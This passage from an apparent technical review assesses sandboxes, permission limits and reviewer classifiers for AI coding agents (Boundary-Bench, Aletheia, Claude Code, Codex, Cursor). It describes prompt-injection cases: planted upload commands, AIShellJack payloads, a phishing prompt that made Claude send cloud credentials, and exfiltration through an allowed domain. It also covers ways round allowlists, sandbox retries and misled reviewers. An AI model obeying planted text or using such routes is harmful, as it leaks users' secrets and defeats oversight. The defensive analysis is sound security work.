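The limits left the success rate on the CompCert compiler task almost unchanged, at 84%, but reduced it on the Caffe task from 90% to 29%. The median cost rose by a factor of 2.9 for CompCert and 3.0 for Caffe. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so a developer who checks only whether the work succeeded would miss the extra cost on CompCert and underestimate it on Caffe.

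The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attribute 97% of the added cost to workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked route and built the missing tools from source code or found substitute data. In a few unusually cheap runs, the agent stopped soon after the first denial.

This persistence is useful for a legitimate task, but it also shows a limit of domain allowlists. When one site is blocked, the same software is often available from another that is allowed. The researchers' own solutions, for example, fetched an R package from a copy on GitHub. An agent that had accepted a planted instruction could look for an allowed route in the same way. GitHub and Amazon's storage service host files from almost anyone, so allowing an agent to contact them does little to limit what it can download. This risk is an inference, since Boundary-Bench had no planted instructions.

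### Bare errors and explained refusals

Part of the extra cost may come from how the agents learned about the limits. An agent can't tell from a 403 error whether trying again would help or which other site is allowed. CapScope, by contrast, returns a reason with each refusal.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal on customer-service tasks. One stated only that the agent's call had not run. The other named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Agents recovered 48 blocked actions with the explanation and 34 without it. With the explanation, task success rose by two to six points for four of the five models, but the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each task ran only once per setting, so these differences are tentative.

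*MetaPermit* (2026) also reports that explanations help agents recover. When agents received only a generic refusal, 70% of the cases with one denial had a second, and the agent completed the user's task in about a third of them.

An agent that knew from the start which folders and domains it could use might avoid some of the failed attempts in Boundary-Bench. The study didn't include that condition, so the losses it measured are best read as the effect of restrictions that the agent has to discover for itself.

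### Earlier tests with a single setting

Other researchers had measured what one fixed form of enforcement costs, mostly on office, shopping and customer-service tasks:

- **CaMeL** turns the user's request into a fixed program and controls how data moves through it. Davidovich and colleagues summarise its original evaluation as a drop in success of several points and a 2.8-fold token overhead.
- **Progent** reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9% on a benchmark called ASB, and Shi and colleagues found task success comparable to that of an undefended agent.
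- **The Verifier Tax** is the name that Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, gave to the cost of having a model check each proposed action. Their checker caught up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, and agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Overall success changed little, for example from 22.7% to 23.3% for one model on airline tasks, but fewer than 5% of runs succeeded without breaking a rule.
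- **AgentDyn** is a benchmark in which the agent has to change its plan as it reads and needs some of the instructions it finds. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, report that GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks without a defence, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL.

CaMeL's result of zero may partly reflect missing preparation, since *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. But Progent's result is hard to reconcile with its earlier results unless the type of task matters a great deal. Li and colleagues found that Progent's policies became less accurate as the number of available tools grew, and the errors accumulated until they blocked almost every useful tool.

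No agent in Boundary-Bench lost nearly as much, probably because the benchmark's limits don't depend on predicting what the task will need. An agent can change its plan freely inside the workspace. That freedom would also let the catalogue script run, so the smaller loss comes with weaker protection against the planted actions that CapScope blocked.

### Predicting the cost before any agent runs

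The split between the two groups of tasks suggests a simple way to test proposed limits. A developer can take a task with a known solution and run that solution under the limits, without an agent. If the solution still works, the limits will probably have little effect on whether agents complete similar tasks. If it fails, the step that failed shows what the agent will have to replace or do without.

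Companies could presumably do this with old bug fixes from their own repositories. They would restore the code to its state before the fix, install the project's dependencies, apply the fix and run the tests, all inside the sandbox. Davidovich and colleagues tested the idea only on Terminal-Bench. An old fix also records only the final edit, not the debugging and searching that led to it, so replaying it could miss permissions an agent needs to find the bug.

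Ordinary bug fixes probably resemble the 50 tasks that the limits hardly affected, though the study has no separate results for bug fixes. The postage repair, for example, needs neither administrator rights nor the network if pytest is already installed.

Other benchmarks support the network part of this inference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) closed the network except for the connection to the model, and eleven agents still solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of 642 tasks from real repositories. Those results don't cover the loss of root or limits on file writes. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) left the network open while agents worked on repository issues, and web access made up less than 1% of their tool calls. But a single download can be essential if the repair needs a new dependency.

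Two of the 32 tasks with broken reference solutions are close to bug fixes, so the inference has exceptions. In the git recovery task, the official solution relied on a name and email address stored in the administrator's home folder, because git requires both to record a merge. In the other task, a crash in a C++ program, the official solution used a debugger and changed a system setting. The researchers found solutions to both that stayed inside the workspace. They fixed the crash by editing a single source file. The git task only required storing the name and email address in a folder the agent could write to, which a developer could do once before the agent starts.

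## Aletheia: removing one permission at a time

A reference solution that still works under Boundary-Bench's limits shows that its task never needed the blocked access. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to instruction files such as AGENTS.md. It runs a coding task with every permission that a file's instructions would require, then again with one permission removed. If both results pass the same tests, the task didn't need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious. The group, which is not the one that built Progent, calls this permission-minimality testing.

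Developers would use Aletheia to check an instruction file before trusting it, not to restrict an agent during ordinary work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such files, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories.

### From instructions to declarations

A language model translates the requests in the instruction file into declarations in a small typed language, SystemDSL. Each declaration pairs an operation with a resource, such as reading one file, running one program or connecting to one host. A type checker rejects mismatches, such as a network operation aimed at a file path. Aletheia also compares the declarations with the original text, looks for requests the model missed, and revises the translation if it finds a problem.

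PORTICO's contracts, which Santos-Grueiro wrote by hand, list the access a task should have, whereas Aletheia's declarations list the access the suspect text would use, whether or not the task needs it.

The translating model must therefore read text that an attacker may have written. If planted text caused it to leave out a request, Aletheia would never test the corresponding permission. Shi and colleagues don't report any attacks aimed at this step.

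### Four runs for one rename

In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` in `cart.py` to `calculate_total` without changing its behaviour. The repository's instruction file includes an instruction to upload `artifact.tar` to `victim-host` with the file-transfer program `scp` before renaming the function. If an agent did both, its patch could still pass every test, so testing the code alone would not reveal the upload.

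The upload instruction produces three declarations, and Aletheia runs the task four times:

| Run | Read `artifact.tar` | Run `scp` | Connect to `victim-host` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Without the archive | Withheld | Allowed | Allowed |
| Without the transfer program | Allowed | Withheld | Allowed |
| Without the connection | Allowed | Allowed | Withheld |

Every run starts from a fresh copy of the project, so a rename from one run can't help the next. A file with n declarations needs n + 1 runs.

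The agent sees the upload instruction in all four runs, so that only its permissions differ between them. In the last run, the agent may try the upload, receive an error and carry on with the rename, or it may never try the upload. Either way, it cannot reach the host, so a correct rename shows that the task can succeed without the connection.

Let C be the full configuration, C₋ₚ the configuration without permission p, Y and Y₋ₚ the resulting code, and A the set of operations that a configuration allows. Then

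Unnecessary(p) ⇔ Pass(Y) and Pass(Y₋ₚ) and A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C).

One unnecessary permission is enough to flag the file. A failed run doesn't prove that the removed permission was necessary, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of turns.

### Removals that change nothing

The last condition in the formula requires the removal to take away some real access. Let B be the baseline access that every run has, P the set of declarations, and ⟦p⟧ the access that p provides, including anything it depends on. The full configuration allows

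A(C) = B ∪ ⋃ ⟦p⟧, taken over every p in P,

and removing p takes away only

A(C) \ A(C₋ₚ) = ⟦p⟧ \ A(C₋ₚ).

Withholding a permission p removes only the access that neither the baseline nor another declaration supplies. Suppose the instruction file also tells the agent to read the whole workspace folder, which contains the archive. Withholding the archive permission has no effect, because the folder permission still covers the archive. The rename would pass, but that would not show whether the task needs the archive. Dependencies can overlap in the same way. If two declared scripts both need Python, withholding one script leaves Python available for the other.

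An attacker could exploit this condition with a file that requests every harmful permission twice, in differently worded declarations that provide exactly the same access. Removing either declaration alone changes nothing, so the formula can't mark either as unnecessary. The file should therefore escape unless Aletheia removed equivalent declarations together. Shi and colleagues describe only single removals and did not test such a file.

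### Why the baseline and the tests stay independent

Baseline access covers what the task needs, such as editing its source files and running the available development tools. The evaluator sets it before the comparison and keeps it the same in every run. If the instruction file could change the baseline, an attacker could describe the upload as a prerequisite, and even the restricted runs would allow it. The names in the declarations refer to the same archive, program and host in every run, so a change of target can't cause a difference between runs.

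The tests need the same protection. If the suspect file could determine what counts as success, an attacker could use it to make the tests require the upload. Withholding the connection would then make the tests fail, and the attacker's request would look necessary. For the rename, the tests check that the new name works, that the old one is gone, and that empty, ordinary and discounted inputs still give the right totals. If the developer had asked the agent to publish the archive, the tests would have to check for that too.

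### The attack files

The attack files come from AIShellJack, a test framework that Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) presented in *Your AI, My Shell*. Its 314 payloads are adapted from an open library of security tests and cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Some only list the machine's environment variables, while others overwrite the file that controls remote logins or create new user accounts.

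Liu and colleagues removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration" from the descriptions and placed each description under the heading "MANDATORY FIRST STEP". In tests on Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 2025, with approval prompts switched off, agents ran the intended commands in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the editor, model and project. In a smaller test of the wording, 15 of 20 attacks worked with the full template and none worked when only the debugging excuse remained. Aletheia is less sensitive to wording, because it can flag a request that the agent would have ignored.

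Shi and colleagues tested all 314 attack files and 85 benign ones. Five of the benign files came from AIShellJack, and the other 80 came from a collection of real GitHub instruction files and had been checked by hand by the group. They paired every file with the same rename task. GPT-5.5, at low reasoning effort, translated the files and powered the agent, which the group built for the test. Each run was limited to eight turns.

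### Results

Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files and wrongly flagged three of the 85 benign ones, or 3.5%. With so few benign files, the 95% Wilson interval for the false alarm rate runs from 1.2% to 9.9%.

Even a 3.5% false-alarm rate could mean that most alarms are false. If one instruction file in a thousand contained an attack, checking a thousand files would produce one true alarm and about 35 false ones, and someone would have to review them all.

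The check took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost an average of $0.22 per benign file. Attack files may cost more, since each additional declaration adds a run. Developers would need to repeat the check when a file changes. Zarzycki counted 106,279 commits to agent instruction files, about 18 per repository with such files. Checking after every commit would cost roughly $4 per repository for a single task, so the time spent on false alarms may well matter more than the price.

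Shi and colleagues don't explain the three false alarms individually. They say in general that a permission may be unnecessary for the rename but still support other legitimate work. They also report no comparison with other defences and no ablations to show how much each part of the method contributes.

### What the runs add to a simple comparison

The most useful ablation would skip the runs and flag every declaration that goes beyond the baseline. The baseline already allows the source edit that the rename needs, so any further access is almost certainly unnecessary. This simpler check might have flagged nearly the same files with less computation.

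A developer would learn more from running the task than from the simple comparison if the task needed something outside the baseline, such as a package download. The comparison would flag the download request even though it was legitimate, whereas a run without permission to download would fail and so raise no alarm. The rename can't demonstrate this advantage.

The low number of false alarms is harder to explain. In Zarzycki's census, an estimated 72.6% of repositories with instruction files had at least one rule about building, the environment or delivery. A rename needs no package installation or container build, so more than three alarms among 85 files would have been unsurprising. Perhaps the baseline already included most of the tools for such work. The test environment may also have lacked some of them, which would have prevented a valid comparison. The paper doesn't sort the 82 unflagged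 files by reason, so it is unclear how many had only modest requests and how many Aletheia could not properly test.

A wider baseline would reduce false alarms, but it would also give planted requests more permitted access to use.

### Were the two kinds of access separable?

For every attack file, GPT-5.5 completed the rename both with all the declared permissions and with at least one of them withheld, even though the file still contained an instruction to do something else first. A limit could therefore deny part of the access requested in these attacks without preventing the task. This is encouraging for permission limits in general, because they can stop a planted action without harming the task only if the task does not need the same access.

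The published totals support a weaker claim than complete separation because they count files rather than permissions. Attack files contain ordinary coding rules as well as the payload, and Shi and colleagues don't report which permission triggered each alarm. Withholding one permission may also leave the agent another way to carry out the attack. Without `scp`, for example, it might upload the archive with a different program if the sandbox allowed one. The evaluation didn't count injected side effects, so it doesn't show how often the agent completed tasks without them.

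These attacks were also unusually easy to separate from the task. Creating a user account or changing the remote-login file has nothing to do with renaming a function, and limiting writes to the project directory would block both. The planted actions in CapScope's test stayed inside the project, so Aletheia's perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle attacks of that kind.

### Weak tests and overly strict tests

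A needed permission can look unnecessary if the tests miss part of the work. Suppose an instruction file tells the agent to regenerate the documentation after it renames a public function. The agent needs to run the documentation program to finish the job, but tests that check only the function would pass without it, so Aletheia would flag a legitimate instruction.

Tests in real projects often have gaps. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and rejected about one in five of the agent patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). In one task, a database password had to be converted to text before use. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 faulty patches passed.

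Stricter tests can introduce the opposite error by rejecting correct solutions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Aletheia can classify a permission as unnecessary only if both runs pass, so an overly strict test could let an attack file through.

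### One task and a repository's whole workload

Few of the instructions in a typical instruction file apply to a rename. Zarzycki estimates that 49.7% of repositories with instruction files have rules about verifying work before declaring it done, and 48.2% have rules about writing tests. Other rules cover pull requests and releases. An agent needs permission to contact the package registry for a release but not for a rename.

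*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of tasks matters. Its system examines skills, including any scripts they contain, and removes individual actions instead of permissions. It maps the possible paths through each skill and generates a task for each path that reaches a suspicious action. A language model, rather than functional tests, then judges whether the action was authorised and whether the task still succeeds without it.

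SkillScope detected 95 of 100 skills with excessive actions. When the researchers generated tasks from each skill's general description instead of its mapped paths, it detected only 76. Poor task coverage can therefore hide excessive access as well as cause false alarms.

They also tested two ways of acting on the findings. Deleting every action that had been unnecessary or unauthorised in at least one task left only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks completable. Limiting each action to the tasks that called for it kept all 249 completable and cut excessive uses from 472 to 54. For Aletheia, this suggests withholding a flagged permission from the tested task but not from every task in the repository.

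### Removing several permissions together

A task may need a permission only after another has been removed. Shi and colleagues give the example of two editing tools that can each perform the rename. The task still succeeds if only one is removed, so Aletheia would mark both as unnecessary, but removing both could make the edit impossible.

A task may not have a single smallest set of sufficient permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. In 29.8% to 33.3% of the tasks built from Microsoft's table, at least two minimal sets were sufficient and neither allowed everything the other did. The share was 3.2% for tasks built from Google's resource groups. The rates may differ for files and commands in a repository.

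A developer could instead remove permissions cumulatively, leaving each one out if the task still passes and restoring it if the task fails. This also takes n + 1 runs. If the agent performed reliably, the task would need every permission left in the final set, although a different order of removal might produce a different set. Aletheia starts again from the full list each time, which keeps each finding easy to interpret but doesn't produce a policy that a developer can apply directly.

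### Attacks that need no extra permission

Aletheia can't flag an attack that uses only baseline access, because it never removes that access. Bouras and colleagues' signing-key example could be such a case, since the planted action is an edit to source code. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task in which the user's request and the planted one use the same tool to update different scheduled payments.

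Liu and colleagues came close to this when they changed AIShellJack's template so that the agent would write each command into `main.py` and run that file, instead of running the command directly in the terminal. In 277 of 314 tests, the agent's code contained the malicious pattern. Aletheia might still catch many of these payloads if its translator declared the programs and files that the hidden commands use. But if the payload were only a harmful change to `cart.py`, the rename would already need permission to write to that file.

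## The sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Most developers rely on the limits that come with their tools, rather than writing a contract for each bug or testing an instruction file by removing permissions one at a time. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent built into the code editor Cursor can all run shell commands in an operating-system sandbox. The companies choose the sandbox's default settings without knowing the repository or the task, and their defaults are similar. Commands can change files in the project folder, but most access outside it needs an exception.

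### Seatbelt and bubblewrap

On macOS, all three tools use Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework. They run each command under a profile, a set of rules about files, network access and other resources that macOS enforces.

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the machine. According to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a third-party guide to Codex's code, Codex first makes the whole disk read-only, then makes the permitted folders writable, and finally makes a few protected subfolders read-only again. Each step overrides the one before it, so reversing the last two would leave the protected subfolders writable. Cursor mainly uses Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts a process's file access, and falls back on bubblewrap.

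A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the hostname of each connection against a list of allowed domains. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect the encrypted contents.

### The default limits

The table gives the defaults for local use, as the companies documented them between June and November 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
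|---|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox at first launch** | Off | On | On for shell commands |
| **Commands can write to** | Working folder, one temporary folder, folders the user adds | Workspace and temporary folders | Workspace and temporary folders |
| **Commands can read** | Almost the whole machine | The whole disk (on Linux) | Files outside the workspace as well as inside |
| **Read-only inside the workspace** | `.git/hooks`, `.git/config`, `.vscode`, `.idea`, shell start-up files, most of Claude Code's own configuration | `.git`, `.agents`, `.codex` | `.git/hooks`, `.git/config`, `.vscode`, most configuration files for Cursor and Claude Code |
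| **Network** | No domains until someone approves them | Off | About 100 domains for package managers and language tools |

In the postage example, an agent could edit `src/postage.py` and run pytest in any of these sandboxes without an exception. But the catalogue script would run too, as it would under Boundary-Bench's limits.

The limits on reading are the loosest. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so Anthropic advises users to name the ones they want to protect. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, users have since October 2026 been able to choose a stricter setting in which the agent asks before reading anything outside the workspace. Codex has a beta feature for finer rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example in which commands can write to the workspace but can't read or write its `.env` files.

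The read-only subfolders contain settings that could widen the agent's access. For example, if a sandboxed command could edit Claude Code's settings, it could grant permissions to later commands. More generally, trusted programs outside the sandbox may later act on files that an agent wrote in a permitted folder.

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file tools. It also doesn't cover external tool servers and hooks, which run on the user's machine with full access. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that applies the same sandbox to everything.

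### Settings that arrive with the repository

In Aletheia, the file being tested can't control the baseline. The shipped tools are less strict, because teams like to share settings through the repository. A project's settings can add writable folders and network domains to Cursor's sandbox, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*. In Claude Code, project settings can exempt whole commands from the sandbox. Both tools let a company impose limits that a repository can't loosen, but an individual developer has to remember to check the project's settings file.

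Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it applies the folder's settings. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, three flaws that became known between mid-2025 and January 2026 let a repository run code before the user had answered. Anthropic fixed them by having Claude Code read the project's configuration only after the user accepts.

### When a command needs more

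In Claude Code's ordinary mode, a command that contacts a new domain pauses while the user decides whether to allow it. The user can allow the domain for the rest of the session or for future sessions too. In auto mode, where a model reviews actions in place of the user, Claude lists the domains each command needs. If the reviewer approves, the domains stay open only while that command runs. These approvals resemble PORTICO's temporary grants, except that a model decides and no contract limits what it can approve.

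If a command fails for another reason, such as a blocked write, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. The user or the reviewing model normally has to approve the retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves it. A rule that a developer wrote assuming the command would run inside the sandbox can therefore let it run outside without a prompt. A strict mode turns these retries off.

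Anthropic acknowledges that this arrangement is weak because a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

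Codex asks before it edits a file outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network. If the same requests keep coming up, OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends adding a writable folder or a rule that lets commands with a given prefix run outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the basic network setting gives commands access to the whole internet, and users who want to allow only certain domains have to turn on a second feature.

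Cursor sends any command that can't run in the sandbox to a classifier, a small model that allows or blocks it. The classifier can first read files on the user's machine, such as a script that the command would run. If it blocks the command, the agent can try another approach or ask the user.

### Work that fails or needs an exception

Most entries in the next table concern Claude Code because Anthropic publishes a long troubleshooting guide for its sandbox. Codex and Cursor don't necessarily have fewer problems.

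| Work | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | Codex starts without network access, and Claude Code stops at each new domain | Approve the connection or allow the domain in advance |
| Docker commands | They don't work in Claude Code's sandbox | Exempt the particular commands |
| Running the agent inside a container | Bubblewrap may fail to start in Claude Code and Codex | Rely on the container as the boundary, or weaken the inner sandbox |
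| `git merge` and `git checkout` | They fail in Claude Code if they have to replace a protected file | Approve a retry outside the sandbox or run the command by hand |
| Git over SSH | It fails in Claude Code on macOS | Switch to HTTPS or exempt the git commands |
| Database clients | Most ignore Claude Code's proxy, so they can't connect | Run the command outside the sandbox |
| A server already running on the same machine | Claude Code's commands can't reach it | Change a setting on macOS, or run the command outside the sandbox on Linux |
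| Jest, a JavaScript test runner | It can hang or fail because its file watcher doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox | Run `jest --no-watchman` |
| `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` on macOS | They may fail to verify secure connections in Claude Code | Exempt the tool |

Codex probably requires approval even for a local git commit, because a commit writes to the `.git` folder and Codex protects that whole folder. Claude Code and Cursor protect only parts of it.

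UT Austin tells students in its course slides that package installs fail in Codex unless they turn the network on. Codex's cloud version avoids this problem by downloading the dependencies in a set-up phase, after which the agent works offline by default. OpenAI removes any secrets stored for the set-up before the agent starts. A developer could do much the same locally by installing the dependencies first.

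Cursor's built-in domain list covers most package installs, but an agent may still stop to ask for approval to contact a domain on the list. A user reported this happening with apache.org in a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*. The person who replied reproduced the fault. The model had requested general network access because it had no information about which domains were already allowed, and Cursor treated this as a request for more permission.

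Several of these failures affect testing but not editing. If a project's tests use a database in a Docker container, the agent can fix a bug inside the sandbox but can't confirm the fix there. The exception it needs may also be far broader than the task requires. In Claude Code, an exempted command runs with no file or network limits, so Anthropic suggests allowing access to just one folder or domain when that would be enough.

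Users sometimes make broad exceptions to the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One had set it to always allow a command that starts a second Codex session without restrictions. Cursor had the same problem with its command allowlist. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, entries for even ordinary programs such as `find` gave agents more permission than the company wanted, and it built a sandbox instead of a more detailed allowlist. Cursor now describes the allowlist as "best-effort, not a security boundary".

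None of the three companies reports how many tasks fail because of its sandbox. Boundary-Bench measured such losses, but under limits of its own.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked the user to approve writes, shell commands and network access. According to Anthropic, users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and within weeks some were paying less attention to them, which the company calls approval fatigue. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) describes the same pattern at Cursor and adds that it gets worse when engineers switch between the prompts of several agents.

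Most commands that an agent proposes are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of them. The 93% approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

Stronger evidence comes from a later test in which Anthropic had people approve or refuse an agent's commands, including 1,053 dangerous ones. The testers stopped only 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers may be less careful with a practice project than developers are with their own machines, but that wouldn't explain the decline during a session.

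Experienced users seem to supervise Claude Code differently from new users. They let it act without approval about twice as often, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. This kind of supervision depends on users noticing when the agent goes off course, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more complex commands and work in groups.

### Fewer prompts and finished work

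Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Developers may pay more attention to the prompts that remain, but Anthropic doesn't give a separate approval rate for them.

The 84% figure measures the drop in permission prompts, not how many tasks the agent finished. Prompts fall when useful commands run safely inside the sandbox, but they also fall when a command fails there and the agent gives up or finds a worse solution without asking. An agent that finished fewer tasks could therefore show the same reduction. To measure the effect on task completion, Anthropic would have to compare how many assigned tasks the agent finished with the sandbox on and off.

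OpenAI's closest figures come from its internal use of Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second agent answers approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Users were therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction, though OpenAI gives a rounder figure of 200.

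Cursor says its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

These three numbers can't be used to rank the tools, because Anthropic and Cursor measured the effect of adding a sandbox, while OpenAI measured the effect of replacing the person who answers requests to go outside the sandbox. Only OpenAI's snapshot also shows how often the work required leaving the sandbox. About 7% of actions did, and the reviewer judged nearly all of those acceptable. If those judgments were right, refusing those actions would mostly have produced false denials.

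### Credentials sent at a user's request

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran a phishing exercise on a colleague. The researcher sent an email that looked like a normal request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among some routine set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

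All 25 attempts used one prompt, so the result is little evidence of how often other prompts would work. The model's training and the classifiers didn't help because they look for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked. A file limit could have kept the credentials out of reach, and a network limit could have blocked the upload whatever the reason for it.

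Claude Code's default sandbox settings would have given only partial protection. They allow commands to read credential files. In the ordinary mode, they would have prompted the employee for approval before connecting to an unknown domain, but the employee already believed that the request was genuine. A file rule blocking access to the credentials, or the stricter network setting that refuses unknown domains without asking, would have taken that decision away from the employee.

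After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the post could itself act as an injection. The team then added a marker to the thread to detect any agent that picked up the prompt.

### Files that left through an approved domain

Data can escape even when the network limit works as designed, as another case, involving Cowork, shows. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and contact only approved domains. One of those domains is for Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work.

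Someone outside the company found that an attacker could exploit this with a malicious file in the user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations.

Permission to contact Anthropic's service had also allowed programs to upload files to anyone's account on it. Anthropic had thought of the list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations, but after this case it began to treat each domain on the list as permission for everything a program can do there.

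The company changed the proxy to forward a request to the service only if the request carries the token that Cowork issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. Like the file name in Hardy's story, the domain name isn't enough to decide whether to allow a request, because it doesn't indicate whose account will receive the data.

Cursor's default list has the same weakness as Boundary-Bench's because it includes GitHub, Google's APIs and Cloudflare's storage service, which can all accept uploads as well as provide packages. Anthropic warns of a similar risk for users who add GitHub to Claude Code's list. A narrower rule would have to examine each request, so the proxy would need to decrypt the traffic.

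### Adding a model's judgment

File and network limits treat a command the same way whatever its purpose. A block on uploads would have stopped the phishing attack, but it would also stop an agent whose user had asked it to publish a release. If the user allows network access for the release, the limit no longer protects against an injected instruction to upload something to the same place. A model that is given the user's request might allow the release and refuse the injected upload.

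More users may also keep the sandbox on if a reviewing model makes it tolerable. Trębacz and colleagues observed that frustrated Codex users switched to full access, which removes the sandbox, or wrote broad exceptions like the one for `python`. Gomes and McPeak make a related case for Cursor's classifier in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, since users who see too many prompts stop reading them.

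Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that, according to Anthropic, catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than it should, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. In the later test with 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The two tests used different commands, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier improved. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a human tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had let through.

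A false alarm rate of 0.4% is low for a single command but adds up over a task. If an agent needs 50 harmless commands and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is

1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵⁰ ≈ 18%.

Many of these refusals needn't end the task. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time when its reviewer refused an action. The reviewer explains each refusal, and explanations also helped agents in the tests by Sankar and colleagues.

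OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, counting attacks that ran external code, leaked secrets or uploaded data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the count also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses in this broader count were too minor to block and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. Cursor gives no comparable rates for its classifier.

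Training can also make the working model less likely to follow planted text. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt each one, the rate was 5% to 6%. Anthropic has since released several newer models, but the gap between the two rates still matters for coding agents because someone who plants text in a popular repository may get many attempts.

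### What the reviewers miss

The main objection to these checks is that a model can still approve a dangerous command. In Anthropic's test, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, so requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would still have let through 110, or about one in ten of the dangerous commands.

Repeated attempts can also make a harmful action more likely to get through. With a catch rate of 83% and independent decisions, a harmful action would get through within three attempts about 43% of the time. Decisions on similar requests probably aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a persistent agent can also reword its request. Codex's Auto-review therefore ends the run after repeated denials.

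OpenAI's human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are fixing the cases they know about but don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. Anthropic likewise describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

Claude Code's defaults don't quite match that advice. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, but in October its documentation still listed the sandbox as off until the user turns it on. A developer who keeps the defaults therefore has the classifier but not the sandbox's operating-system limits. Judging by Anthropic's test, that developer is still better protected than one who approves nearly every prompt. But in a repeat of the phishing case, where the user seems to want the upload, the classifier would be the only automatic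 check before the credentials were uploaded.

When ordinary actions trigger too many reviews, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox boundary, for example by adding a narrow writable folder, before teaching the reviewer to approve more. This leaves fewer decisions to a model that can make mistakes.

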